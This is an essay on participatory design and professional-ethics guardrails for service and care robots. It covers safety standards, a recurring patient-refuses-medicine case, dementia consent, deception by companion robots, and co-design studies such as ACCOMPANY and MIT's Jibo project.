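# Participatory design and professional-ethics guardrails for service robots in healthcare, justice and welfare

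## Service robots, the people they affect and the duties of the professions they enter

Service robots perform useful tasks for people or institutions outside industrial production. They clean floors, guide visitors through hospitals, remind patients to take medicine, keep isolated older people company and patrol public places. There are two broad ways to decide how such a robot should behave. Participatory design (often called co-design) gives the people the robot affects a part in the decisions, whereas ordinary user research only studies them. The other approach takes the duties of the profession the robot enters, such as nursing or social work, and builds them into the robot as constraints.

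Much of the literature relies on the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a robot as a powered mechanism, programmable in at least two axes, that moves within its surroundings to do a task and has some autonomy. Autonomy here means that the robot can act on what its sensors register without human intervention. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues note in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (2025) that this definition excludes software without a body, such as a voice assistant, and 3D printers, which only follow their programs. Many machines that meet the definition contain little or no artificial intelligence.

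*Exploring fairness in service robotics* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025) gives two everyday examples of service robots: the Roomba, which finds its own way around a home while vacuuming, and Starship's delivery robots, which carry food and parcels across university campuses. Socially assistive robots, which help mainly through talk, reminders and company, are the most relevant here. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, describes two such robots: Giraff, a telepresence robot that connects older people with relatives or care staff by video, and Pepper, a talking humanoid that care facilities have used as a fitness instructor and storyteller. The review distinguishes these from physically assistive robots, which fetch, carry and lift, but notes that the two groups overlap.

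Most professional service robots are sold for uses outside healthcare, justice and welfare. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted almost 250,000 sales in 2025, nearly half of them robots that move goods. Hospitality robots, mostly machines for guidance, information and telepresence, were the second-largest category. Full-size humanoids accounted for about 7,000 sales.

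### What a body adds

A chatbot can harm people by giving bad advice, but a robot can also injure them physically, for example by knocking them over. Araiza-Illan and colleagues give the example of a pizza delivery robot that travels along the pavement. It has to be safe for passers-by who are not its customers, such as people with pushchairs, children on their own and people who have trouble walking.

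Robots that lift or steady someone apply force to a body that may be frail, and engineers have lacked firm figures for how much force is too much. *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014) came with a warning that there existed no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions.

Care robots also bring cameras and microphones into private rooms. Leineweber and colleagues found that privacy is a major theme of the literature, because the robots collect health data and send it elsewhere. Some researchers they reviewed see an advantage in robots, which have no personal interest in what they record, whereas a human carer intrudes simply by being there. I expect that advantage to shrink when someone operates the robot remotely. Giraff is designed to work that way, and the International Federation of Robotics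 reports that humanoids in current use often need a teleoperator too.

People tend to treat a thing that moves by itself, apparently towards a goal, as a social being, and they may become attached to it. Designers strengthen this tendency when they give the thing a face and a voice. Araiza-Illan and colleagues list deception and one-sided bonds among the resulting worries. According to several publications in the elderly-care review, the risk of deception is highest when robots that look like humans or animals keep company with people who have dementia. The same review quotes the counterargument that, during a pandemic, the alternative to a robot's company may be no company at all. Both points seem right to me, but they give the designer of a companion robot conflicting goals.

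A robot is harder to get rid of than an app. It remains in the room even when switched off, and a care home resident may have no say over whether it stays.

All this widens the group of affected people, which in the design literature includes everyone whose life the robot changes. Direct stakeholders interact with the robot, such as the resident and the nurse who reads its messages. Indirect stakeholders are affected without interacting with it, such as a daughter who visits less often because the robot is there, or a roommate whose conversation its microphone picks up. Research has not given all these people equal attention. Leineweber and colleagues sorted their material by three groups (people who receive care, those who provide it, and society with its health system). They identified at least 60 ethical aspects at the broadest level, most of which concerned the people who receive care.

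### A patient refuses medicine

One situation runs through much of this subject. A robot reminds a patient that it is time to take a medicine, and the patient says no. The robot can accept the answer, it can ask again in an hour, or it can tell somebody. Each choice is defensible in some version of the story. If the medicine is a mild painkiller and the patient dislikes feeling drowsy, a second reminder is nagging. If it is insulin, silence could kill. The patient may have understood the choice perfectly well, or may have dementia and believe that the dose went down an hour ago. (Some researchers have tried to compute the right answer from cases that ethicists had judged, a method with a section of its own below.)

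Medical ethics has four principles for a case like this. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (2023), a study of ethics for care robots, traces them partly to the Hippocratic oath, which required physicians to help patients, do no harm and keep what they learned confidential.

- **Respect for autonomy**: people decide about their own bodies and choices. A robot that asks before it rolls into a bedroom respects this.
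- **Beneficence**, or doing good, demands active steps for a person's welfare and is more than keeping out of trouble. A telepresence robot that connects an isolated resident with her family serves it.
- **Non-maleficence**, or avoiding harm. A care home risks breaching it by giving a robot work that the machine cannot yet do reliably.
- **Justice**, in the sense of fair distribution. Speech recognition works better for some accents than for others, so a talking robot may serve some residents worse than their neighbours.

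The same study adds a fifth principle from AI ethics, explainability, because patients have a legitimate reason to know what a health recommendation is based on. The principles do not settle the medicine case, since autonomy favours leaving the patient alone, beneficence favours trying again, and non-maleficence favours calling someone if the missed dose is dangerous. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* concedes that the principles' implications can remain unclear, for instance when nobody is sure what the patient wants.

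The principles also bind different people around the robot in different ways. If the robot works on a hospital ward, for example, a nurse there would normally ask why a patient refuses a drug, explain what may follow, record the refusal and inform the doctor who prescribed it. If the patient understands the decision, the nurse must accept it and may not hide the tablet in food. The nurse may share what they have learned only within the care team.

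When a prisoner refuses medication in a cell, the officer is usually not a clinician and should not judge the treatment, but must protect the prisoner from harm and keep the institution secure. A prisoner who has not swallowed a tablet may be saving it for an overdose, or another prisoner may be forcing him to hand it over. The officer therefore has reason to look for the tablet and tell health staff at once. The prisoner cannot walk away, and an entry in a log can have disciplinary consequences.

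Now put the robot in the flat of somebody who lives alone on a disability benefit and whom a welfare worker visits weekly. The worker typically has no authority over the treatment and no power to search. Her duties are to respect how the client chooses to live, to notice neglect or abuse, and to help the client keep what the law entitles him to. Her particular danger is the data trail. If the agency that pays the benefit receives a list of refused doses, an official may read it as a failure to cooperate. (A fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty to someone who depends on one's judgment, would speak directly to whose side the robot is on.)

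The details vary by country and employer, but in all three places the robot could run the same software and send the same message, "dose refused". The professions would mainly disagree about who should receive it.

A norm states what the robot should or should not do in a kind of situation, such as "do not tell relatives about a refused dose unless the patient has agreed." A guardrail is a technical or organisational constraint that keeps the robot's behaviour within such norms. For this norm, it might be code that blocks messages to any number the patient has not approved, or a house rule that a nurse must approve every message before it is sent. A hospital can easily have norms without guardrails, for example by printing them in a leaflet without enforcing them. Guardrails without a stated norm are also common, as when a programmer picks a default for how often a reminder repeats and nobody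 discusses it.

### What the general standards cover and leave out

A manufacturer looking for existing norms would probably begin with ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots (such as exoskeletons) and person carriers. It requires the maker to identify hazards, design them out where possible, guard against the rest and inform the user. The hazards it addresses are those of machinery, such as batteries, sharp shapes, noise, falls and collisions. BSI, the British standards body, told consumers in a brochure that the standard does not cover ethical issues. BSI has a separate guide to the ethical design of robots, BS 8611.

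ISO is replacing that edition with *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers professional as well as personal service robots. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and in June 2026 its catalogue still listed the draft as under approval and the 2014 edition as in force. A webinar page by the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may already be out or close to it, but I have found no confirmation from ISO.

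The version that ISO put to a vote in 2024, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), drops the clauses on person carriers and adds new ones on cybersecurity and data protection. It also has clauses on autonomous decisions and on whether people notice the robot. ISO still limits the scope "primarily to human safety" and still excludes medical devices and robots for "military or public force" use. A medicine-reminder robot in a private flat therefore probably falls under the standard, but may fall outside it once regulators class it as a medical device. A police robot falls outside the standard, and a prison robot may too.

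The standard covers psychological harm only thinly. The 2014 edition includes a clause on hazards due to stress, according to the contents list from SFS, the Finnish standards association. The 2024 draft has a subclause headed "Mental stress", next to one on physical stress and posture, but it takes up at most one page in a document of more than 120. No clause heading mentions attachment, deception or the loss of human company, the harms that most worry writers on care robots. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues complain more broadly that rules for robots focus on physical safety and neglect psychological safety, privacy and cybersecurity. The new clauses partly address privacy and cybersecurity.

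Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, goes further in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that safety in a home depends on the person as well as the robot. The robot changes what the person does, the person's reaction changes what the robot senses and does next, and this loop can create a hazard even when each movement stays within its limits. He says the revision acknowledges such hazards but sets no binding criteria or test methods for them. I think this needs a qualification, since the 2024 draft does list verification and validation under autonomous decisions. Lee's point still holds if read narrowly, because testing whether the robot decides correctly does not test how the robot and a confused or frightened resident affect each other over a month.

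He also asks whose way of walking sets the baseline for "normal" behaviour, and who chose it. The drafters were aware of the problem. In a footnote to two of the standards the draft relies on, one about how fast parts of the human body approach a machine and one about ergonomics, they require anyone using the figures to consider whether these fit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This leaves the manufacturer to judge. Lee says that older adults, often the main intended users of home care robots, have no systematic place in the working groups that write the standard, and Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues likewise describe robot standards as the work of private companies or small groups. ISO's rules let national bodies and outside organisations join its committees, so a charity for older people could in principle get a seat, but the right to apply for one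 is much weaker than an invitation.

IEEE (2021), an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7000 as a model process for addressing ethical concerns while a system is being designed. An organisation that follows it consults selected stakeholders, identifies and ranks their values, and records which design requirements follow from each value, so that a reviewer can later check how "privacy" or "dignity" was handled. The 2021 edition is current, with no revision under way, and ISO (2022) has adopted the same text under the number 24748-7000. The process can cover psychological harm, but only if a participant raises it, and the organisation chooses which stakeholders to consult. The standard also offers no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply the values. A team could follow every step and document a requirement that the robot respect a patient's refusal, but still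 have to work out for itself what the software does when the patient pushes the tablet away.

A manufacturer therefore has one standard mostly about the machine's physical safety and another about how to hold the conversation. Neither specifies whether the patient, the nurse, the family, the profession or the company decides what the robot should do when the patient says no, or how that decision comes to govern the machine.

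## Whose views count, and how far they should bind a robot

Participatory design began with workers who wanted a say over the machines they would have to use. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, trace it to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where employees helped design the technology used in their workplaces. In Norway, the metalworkers' union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, and Norwegian unions later negotiated agreements that gave employees rights over the introduction of new computer systems.

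American corporations took up the practice in the same period for a different reason. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participation in AI, describes how makers of office technology brought users into the design process to improve products and save time and money. Customers got somewhat better products, but the users who took part did not necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power.

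A care home resident is in a weaker position than a Norwegian metalworker. She has no union, cannot strike, and depends every day on the staff who bring in the robot. *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* describes a co-design exercise with older people and their caregivers, meant to give older people back some influence over technology that they barely control and that increasingly delivers their services. Some participants were enthusiastic about robots but also worried about safety, the work of using one, its financial cost and its social drawbacks.

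### How much say

Participation can range from receiving a leaflet to casting a vote. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government's Model Cities programme on citizen participation, ranked its forms on an eight-rung ladder. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people round or cure them of their objections. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can hear and speak, but officials need not act on what they say. Arnstein called this tokenism. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a share in the decision.

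For a robot, four degrees are enough. Suppose that a care home wants its medicine robot to report refused doses to a nurse.

| Degree of say | What the residents can do | Who settles the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn that the robot will report refusals | The home |
| Consulting | Say that they would rather it asked again first | The home, which may ignore them |
| Deciding jointly | Negotiate with staff over when it reports, and to whom | Residents and staff together |
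| Veto | Block the reporting | Nobody, until someone proposes a rule that the residents let pass |

Arnstein treated a veto as one form of delegated power. It is an odd form, because its holder can stop a rule but not write a better one. For example, a resident who can send the robot out of her room may have had no say in what it reports. For any project that calls itself participatory, it therefore helps to ask which decisions the participants could have changed.

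The scoping review *Older adults’ participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology* found that older people were more often consulted than involved as full co-designers, and that they took part mostly in the early and late phases of projects. Design thinking typically starts with learning about users and ends with testing prototypes on them. If older people are involved mainly in those phases, designers probably make the choices in between without them, such as which problem the robot should solve.

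### The argument for following what participants want

The argument that the views of affected people should govern a robot has four steps:

1. People who live with a robot know things about it that its designers do not.
2. People who bear the consequences of a rule have a claim to a say in it.
3. A participatory process captures their considered view.
4. The robot's norms should therefore follow what the process finds.

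There is good evidence that professionals who use robots in their work learn things an engineer would hardly have predicted. *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* (Ware, Rigaud and colleagues, 2025, BMC Geriatrics) reports interviews with 20 professionals who had used social robots with older people in and around Paris. When NAO, a small humanoid robot, was slow to answer, some older people feared that they had caused the fault. Others thought it was alive and worried that it had hurt itself. The staff learned to ask NAO aloud whether it was tired, which reassured people.

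Prospective users can also spot hazards in advance. ACCOMPANY, a European project of the early 2010s, developed a robot for older people living alone and asked focus groups to discuss several scenarios. In one, the robot encourages its owner to walk more. Participants pointed out that she could become dehydrated if the robot refused to fetch her a drink and she refused to get up.

A care home resident knows how the sixth reminder of the day feels, but she may not know which of her tablets is dangerous to miss or who can read the robot's logs, so the designer also needs a pharmacist and a security engineer. It would be strange to discount the resident's views because she does not know pharmacology, since nobody would drop the pharmacist for never having lived in a care home.

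A more serious difficulty is that people often judge robots they have never encountered. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, a Swiss interview study, showed participants pictures and a YouTube clip of the humanoid Pepper, then asked for their views of it as a companion. The ACCOMPANY groups discussed imaginary households and did not have a clear idea of what the robot would record. First impressions also shift easily. One neuropsychologist told Ware and colleagues that her or his team had mixed reactions to a description of a robot but was fascinated after seeing it work. But a demonstration usually shows a machine at its best, so the second opinion is not necessarily better.

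*Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments* gradually increased people's exposure to an assistive robot in a simulated home, because unfamiliarity could affect their attitudes. How much familiarity matters depends on the question. People can't tell from a photograph whether a robot's voice will annoy them after a month. But a mother who refuses her medication can say whether her daughter should be told, even if she has never seen the robot, because that question is about her daughter.

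Anyone who has to live under a rule seems entitled to a say in it, but that leaves open how strong the say should be. If each of thirty patients on a ward had a veto, any one of them could decide for the rest. Affected people also disagree with one another. Some professional carers in the ACCOMPANY groups feared that the robot would spy on them at work, while a patient who has suffered rough handling might want it to watch the carers. A sensible rule of thumb is that people should have more say the more a matter is their own. A person who understands the choice should have a veto over whether a robot touches her or enters her bedroom. Residents and staff should decide together what it does in a shared lounge. Where a mistake could badly injure someone else, people may be entitled only to be consulted.

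Even professionals rarely have a say in which robot they work with. None of the 20 people Ware and colleagues interviewed reported having any part in choosing theirs, and one psychologist said the robot had "invited itself into our residence".

### Small samples, unequal power and ageism

The weakest step is inferring people's considered views from a participatory process, partly because the samples are small. In one study from India, 11 people with dementia tested robots, and Ware and colleagues recruited the 20 professionals who were available. ACCOMPANY had 123 participants, which is large for this kind of research, but its researchers still declined to count opinions or generalise from them.

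A small sample is less of a problem for identifying hazards than for choosing default settings. One person is enough to reveal that a robot blocking the way to the kitchen is dangerous. But a manufacturer deciding whether the robot should repeat reminders by default needs to know whether most residents would want that, and eleven people are too few to show it.

Unequal power is harder to correct for, because a bigger sample does not remove it. A resident may praise the robot because the nurse who helps her wash is sitting beside her. Researchers also have power because they decide whom to invite, what to ask and which answers count as feasible.

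*Ageism, Power, and Gaps* (2025) reports on 18 semi-structured interviews in which researchers and designers of socially assistive robots looked back at how they had involved older adults. Most said that involving older people was important, but they treated it as negotiable, and how far they had done it varied considerably. The paper reports both open and implicit ageist attitudes among the interviewees, along with what the paper calls interventionist perspectives. These seemed to shape both the course of the projects and the resulting robots.

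A team that sees older people mainly as a set of deficits will probably ask them which deficit the robot should fix first. Older people may answer sincerely without challenging the team's assumption. In the same interviews, designers also said that working with older people had changed the applications they developed and made them more aware of ageism, which is some grounds for hope. But the study did not interview the older people, who might remember the projects differently.

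Participants may also not share a single view. Sloane and colleagues distinguish a tradition of participatory design that seeks consensus from one that values disagreement. A workshop that has to end with one agreed rule will tend to leave out the views of residents who wanted something else. This is partly avoidable with a robot, since its software can treat two residents differently. A workshop report should therefore record who disagreed and why, as well as what the majority preferred.

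### Acceptance and acceptability

Suppose that a process avoids all these faults. After living with the robot for a month, most of a hundred well-informed residents approve of it telling their children when they refuse a dose. Their approval establishes acceptance, but it cannot settle acceptability, which is whether the behaviour is justified. The arrangement may wrong the few residents who want to keep an illness from their families. Some of the others may approve because they have got used to having no privacy. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that people have lowered to fit what is available.

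Research on robots blurs the distinction between acceptability and acceptance. Ware and colleagues, for instance, write that earlier work has confirmed that robot sessions are acceptable to older people with dementia, their caregivers and staff, but such a finding is about acceptance.

The ACCOMPANY researchers listened to participants but disagreed with some of them. One professional carer liked the idea that patients could no longer cheat once the robot sent their measurements straight to the doctor. The researchers concluded that professionals should not use the robot to check a patient's story without the patient's consent, because patients without robots are free to be less than fully truthful. Some carers feared being watched, but the researchers replied that using the robot to check the quality of care would not violate the carers' privacy.

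A defender of participation can fairly ask who should judge what is justified, if not the affected people. Designers and ethicists have blind spots too, and an expert who overrules residents whenever he disagrees with them has gone back to merely studying them. Many questions also have no right answer beyond what people prefer. If the medicine is a mild painkiller, it is hard to see what could justify two reminders over three except the patient's preference.

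These replies support a weaker claim than the fourth step. A designer should either follow the findings of the process or give the participants the right kind of reason for departing from them. A nurse not being allowed to disclose a diagnosis is a good reason, but the cost of changing the software usually is not.

### When someone else speaks for the patient

Many companion robots are meant for people with dementia, who often have a representative speak for them. *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* reports tests of this small companion robot in three Danish nursing homes. Some residents signed the consent form themselves, but for most of them a spouse, daughter or son signed as their guardian. The regional ethics committee did not need to approve the project, partly because LOVOT was not a medical device.

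A representative can report what the person would have wanted, which a long-married spouse may know, or judge what is good for the person now. Relatives do not always separate these two tasks, and they also have interests of their own, such as getting fewer phone calls at night.

Representatives can also be wrong about the people they speak for. In the ACCOMPANY groups, relatives and professional carers tended to describe older people as stubborn and expected them to have trouble accepting a robot. One participant thought their father would just say to switch it off. The older participants did not always match this description. They did not question the robot's presence, and talked instead about which of its behaviours they would like or dislike. The comparison is imperfect because the older participants came from different families and had joined a research panel. Still, it is a reason not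 to treat a representative's prediction as fact.

People with dementia can often take part themselves. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, 11 people living with dementia each tried three robots while a psychologist rated their engagement. Attention and attitude were generally positive for all three, and the highest-rated robot averaged 5.7 out of 7 for attention. The researchers obtained written consent from every participant and paid them for their time. Engagement in a single session is evidence from the person herself, though it does not show what she thinks about data sharing. In *Designing user centered policy for social robotics*, Dosso (2025) consulted the ageing and dementia community about policy, a more abstract subject.

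In their Paris study, Ware and colleagues set out to write ethical guidelines for using robots with people who have dementia. They based the guidelines on interviews of about 48 minutes each, held between January and June 2022, with seven psychologists, four neuropsychologists, five geriatric physicians, three activity leaders and a psychomotor therapist. The recruitment description mentions nurses, but the participant list includes none. The researchers did not interview patients or relatives, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

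The resulting guidance carefully separates consent from assent. To consent, a person has to understand the situation, weigh the alternatives, choose, and hold to the choice over time. Someone who cannot do all this may still give or withhold assent through words, gestures or facial expressions. Staff have to watch for these signs throughout the session. One geriatrician counted even slight disagreement as a refusal, and under the final recommendations, staff should treat any sign of withdrawal or distress as a refusal to continue.

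The professionals also thought that a refusal need not be permanent. They would offer the robot again on another day and stop only if the person kept turning it down. Both offering again and stopping can be kind, but neither policy sets a limit, so the people running the programme decide how many times a resident has to turn her head away before the offers end.

Patients might also have changed other parts. Several professionals thought that the risk of treating older people like children depends largely on how staff introduce the robot, for instance whether they call it a toy. But an activity leader remembered people who refused it, saying something like "do you take me for a fool?" They may have objected to the activity itself, in which case no choice of words would have helped. The reports of benefits, such as calmer and more talkative patients, also come from the staff who ran the sessions.

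Under the recommendations, staff, families and residents also have different degrees of influence. Staff should help decide whether the home gets a robot and how it fits into the schedule. Families should receive information and be able to give their opinion. Residents can accept or refuse each session, but they have no say in which robot the home gets or what it is for. A home could give them a say by letting them try several robots before it buys any, and by taking their reactions into account when it chooses.

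### A family asks the robot to mislead

A woman with dementia might ask every evening when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. Her children might want the companion robot to tell her that he is working late.

They have a serious case, because the truth would bring her fresh grief each evening, and by the next day she would have forgotten it and ask again. A participatory process might well support them. When the ACCOMPANY groups discussed a man who did not want to join an online fishing forum, one participant suggested pretending to press a wrong button on the robot so that he would come across the forum by accident. People approve such ideas more easily when the person to be tricked is not in the room.

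Leineweber and colleagues note in their review of the ethics of care robots that some authors treat the word "deception" as if it settled that an act is wrong. It helps to look at exactly what the robot would do. The professionals in Paris all agreed that staff should be open about what a robot is and what it is for. Most also thought that a patient who talks to PARO, a robot seal, as if it were alive doesn't need constant correction, and that reminders would spoil something she enjoys. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* found that care providers elsewhere differed in how they felt about treating pet robots as living beings.

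Going along with a belief the patient formed herself is different from planting a false one. Many people who stroke PARO seem to know quite well that it is a machine. But the children made up their script, and the patient cannot check it.

Hidden operators raise the same problem. Staff often control NAO from a computer while it appears to act alone, a set-up researchers call the Wizard of Oz technique. *What helps, what hinders?* classes this under avoiding harm, after focus groups on a robot for dementia group therapy raised it as a form of deception. Ware and colleagues report that some patients tell a robot things they might hesitate to tell a carer. If a carer is secretly listening at the controls, those patients are confiding in the carer without knowing it. One remedy is to keep the operator visible, as in *Let's make up a story*, a study with 16 older adults in a memory care facility,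 where the operator sat beside the robot for ethical as well as practical reasons. Some of the Paris professionals compared the robot to a cordless telephone to help patients understand that somebody else was controlling it.

The robot can tell the widow that she must miss her husband and ask her to talk about him. This answers the feeling behind her question, and it is better than either lying or stating the bare fact. On a very bad evening it may not be enough, and a nurse might then decide that a gentle untruth does the least harm. The nurse can watch the woman's face and stop if she needs to, whereas a stored script would give the same answer even on the evening when the woman remembers the funeral. The children know better than anyone what calms their mother, and the robot's designers should use that knowledge, but it does not give the children authority to decide what she may believe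 about her own life.

### An older person wants to take a risk

The ACCOMPANY focus groups are the best evidence on the opposite conflict, in which the older person knows what he wants and others think it too dangerous. The project's ethicists had proposed six values for home robots: autonomy, safety, independence, privacy, social connectedness, and enablement (helping people gain or regain everyday abilities). They had argued that autonomy should override the others, and then held 21 focus groups at four sites in France, the Netherlands and the UK to see whether potential users agreed. Each group consisted of either older people, informal carers such as relatives and friends, or paid carers.

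All groups discussed the same four households:

- Maria's robot urges her to move about and take her medicine, and visiting health professionals can see whether she does.
- Frank resists his daughter's attempts to get him onto the fishing forum.
- Nina is rude to her carers, and the robot responds with disapproval.
- Louis falls often. He does not want the robot to alert his family, who also want to limit his online gambling.

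The participants mostly looked for a way round the conflict. Older people tended to suggest compromises, relatives relied on persuasion, and paid carers spoke of negotiation. Many also reasoned from the robot's role, saying that it should obey if it was a servant but should not help Louis to gamble if it was more like a nurse, because no nurse would suggest a game of poker. Others assumed that the older person had agreed to certain rules before the robot arrived and should now keep to them.

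Where no compromise was possible, participants generally put autonomy first. They regarded medicine reminders as fairly uncontroversial, but objected to a robot nagging people to stop smoking or drinking. They thought a robot should press its point only for a limited time before giving way to the older person's wishes. They also doubted that a robot could persuade anyone as a human carer does. That was a fair judgment of the robots of the time, but the time limit would matter more for a machine that talks well and can keep going indefinitely.

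Falls were the exception, because in every focus group the predominant feeling was that the robot should summon help even against Louis's wishes. Participants would give him time to get up first, and one paid carer suggested waiting until he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. He could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose whom the robot called, so it need not be his daughters-in-law, but he could not switch the alert off. The researchers took this as a sign that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

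Without the robot, Louis could lie on his floor as long as he liked, and it seems perverse that he should lose this freedom by accepting help. The best reply to this objection is that an alert leaves him most of his choices. He can still send away whoever comes, but if he lies injured overnight he may lose the chance to choose anything. The alert reduces his privacy, though a delay and a contact of his own choosing limit the damage.

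The prior agreement is a weaker basis. One participant held Maria to her agreement only on the assumption that nobody had threatened her with a care home to get it. Another proposed that people sign to accept the robot as an alternative to a care home. A signature given under that threat is weak evidence of what the signer wants. The researchers propose a better process, in which people would learn what the robot can do, say which functions would be useful, and hear how to refuse or withdraw cooperation. They would have trial periods with and without the robot, and normally a veto over who receives the data. If someone kept breaking the agreement, the provider would hold an interview about removing the robot and show the evidence. The interview might also reveal that the agreement was at fault.

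The researchers extend the result for falls to medicine and suggest that the robot should raise an alarm when missed doses become dangerous. This extension is less secure because a patient may have knowingly refused her medicine, whereas a man who cannot get up has not chosen to stay on the floor. The robot, or more realistically a person it contacts, has to find out whether the patient refused the dose, forgot it or was confused before the robot applies the rule for falls.

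The researchers acknowledge limits to their evidence. They wrote the four stories to bring out conflicts between their own six values, which probably made those values more prominent in the answers. The intended user was mentally able and lived alone, so the groups provide little evidence about shared homes or advanced dementia.

### Participation as cover for a decision already made

A company could do everything described so far and still have decided in advance to sell the robot. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They write about machine learning, but draw on the history of international development agencies using participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. In architecture and planning, the workshops that some cities require before granting a permit can also turn into a performance, with the experts ignoring what people ask for.

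Sloane and colleagues distinguish three things called participation. Participation as work is often unpaid and unnoticed, as when users correct a system's errors or make up for its failures. The Paris staff who joked whenever NAO stalled were doing such work. Participation as consultation is a short project that asks people for their views and then ends. Participation as justice is a lasting partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a corporation can manage this, because corporations depend on selling the same product in more and more places.

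Their remedies follow the same division. People whose work improves a system should be able to consent, opt out and be paid. Organisers should design each consultation for its setting and document it. Partnerships should be long-term and open about what the company knows. Their remedies also include a searchable database of design failures, including failures of participation, so that others can learn from them.

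The charge is strong against consultations that could not have changed anything. But it does not show that companies should stop consulting people, because they would then make the same decisions with no objections on record. The best response is to make sham consultations easy to detect. Before the process starts, the care home or manufacturer should state in writing which decisions are open and whether "no robot" is a possible result. Afterwards, it should publish what people asked for, what it changed and why it refused the rest. An outside body, such as a residents' council or a patients' organisation, should keep its own copy of both documents. A company can still stage a consultation, but anyone who compares the two documents will notice.

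Residents of one home in Lyon cannot consent on behalf of a thousand homes elsewhere, and a robot designed around their preferences is not participatory for anyone else. A manufacturer can leave the contested settings for each home to decide with its own residents, much as the ACCOMPANY researchers wanted an individual agreement for each user. That takes time, which care homes have little of. An activity leader in the Paris study explained that even training staff on the robot means finding replacements for them, because residents cannot be left alone. Sloane and colleagues say that lasting partnerships need their own budget, but a home that buys a robot to save labour has little reason to provide one.

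## Methods for finding out which robot behaviour people accept

Before a care home can set up a robot to suit its residents, someone has to find out their preferences and put them in a form software can use. Researchers have tried workshops, year-long collaborations, interviews and polls. These methods differ in who takes part and in how close the results are to instructions a robot could follow.

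### Ethics canvas workshops

An ethics canvas is a worksheet that prompts people to think about one kind of problem at a time. The Social Robot Co-Design Canvas on Ethics covers six: physical safety, data security, transparency, equality across users, emotional consideration and behaviour enforcement (roughly, which habits the robot encourages in people).

In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) used this canvas at three events at the University of Cambridge to discuss robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. Six visitors to a science festival did a short exercise with one of two robots, the child-like QTrobot or the much smaller, toy-like Misty II. Twelve people at a conference for women in computer science and, at a separate event, four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science watched a video of such an exercise. All 22 filled in a canvas.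 The festival visitors then talked to a researcher for about ten minutes, and the other two groups each held a discussion of about forty minutes.

Two of the researchers sorted the written answers into themes and turned these into four questions, which amount to the following:

1. How can anyone tell whether the robot is safe?
2. Whom is it meant to serve, and who helped to design it?
3. To whom do the machine and its data belong?
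4. Why use a robot for this at all?

They want developers to answer these questions in writing before anyone uses the robot, and suggest that the robot should be able to answer them when a user asks.

When asked about ownership, participants in the philosophy group said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data. They worried that they would have to "perform a type of wellness" at work, but thought it might be different if a healthcare provider owned the robot. Identical robots could therefore need different rules about who receives their reports, depending on who owns them.

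The workshops also showed that people differed on how much a robot's cuteness matters, which a team of engineers might have missed. One festival visitor, an engineer, regarded cuteness as a background concern. Others had picked Misty for its cute face and said this helped them relate to it.

A canvas steers people towards the topics printed on it. Two participants noticed that this canvas left out the wider setting, such as what happens when an office installs the robot. Partly for that reason, the researchers went beyond the six issues in their analysis. They did not record the conversations because they wanted people to speak freely, so the findings are based on the canvases and the researchers' notes.

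The bigger limitation is who took part. Axelsson and colleagues chose groups that usually have little influence on robotics, although two of the computer scientists frequently worked with social robots. They did not recruit anyone as a patient, a care home resident or a carer. They considered 22 people enough because new themes had stopped appearing, but that shows only that these groups had no more to add. A resident who depends on staff to switch the robot off might have raised another theme. Even with a complete list of questions, a programmer would still not know how many times a robot should repeat a reminder.

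### A year of designing with the same people

Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, in *Long-Term Co-Design Guidelines*, describe a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that gave people much more time. For a year, 28 people aged 70 to 94, from three US states, worked with the researchers on the design of a home robot. There were seven sessions in three stages:

1. In the opening stage, participants gave an interview about seven possible jobs for a robot, including help with memory, medication and money. They then made a picture of the relationship they imagined having with one.
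2. In the middle stage, they lived with Jibo, a table-top robot with a touchscreen face, for at least a month and in some cases a year. Afterwards they discussed the experience and learned to program the robot themselves, revising how it might talk to them over the course of a day.
3. In the last stage, small groups each wrote at least ten priorities for future robots and everyone voted on them. A final interview returned to the jobs discussed at the start.

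Living with Jibo gave people opinions they could hardly have formed from a picture. One participant loved exchanging greetings with it every morning. Another said its presence went from "sort of cute to creepy" because it kept moving and following them, and they could not leave it on all day. By the end, participants understood that a robot needs personal data to adapt to its user. They wanted to control that trade-off themselves, and an engineer could build a setting for this.

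*Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (2024) compares the first and last interviews, which both asked about specific actions, such as reminding someone to take medicine or phone a relative. For each person and each job, the researchers drew a tree with three branches: what the person would readily accept, what they rejected or hesitated over, and the broader worries behind this. They then merged the individual trees to represent the whole group.

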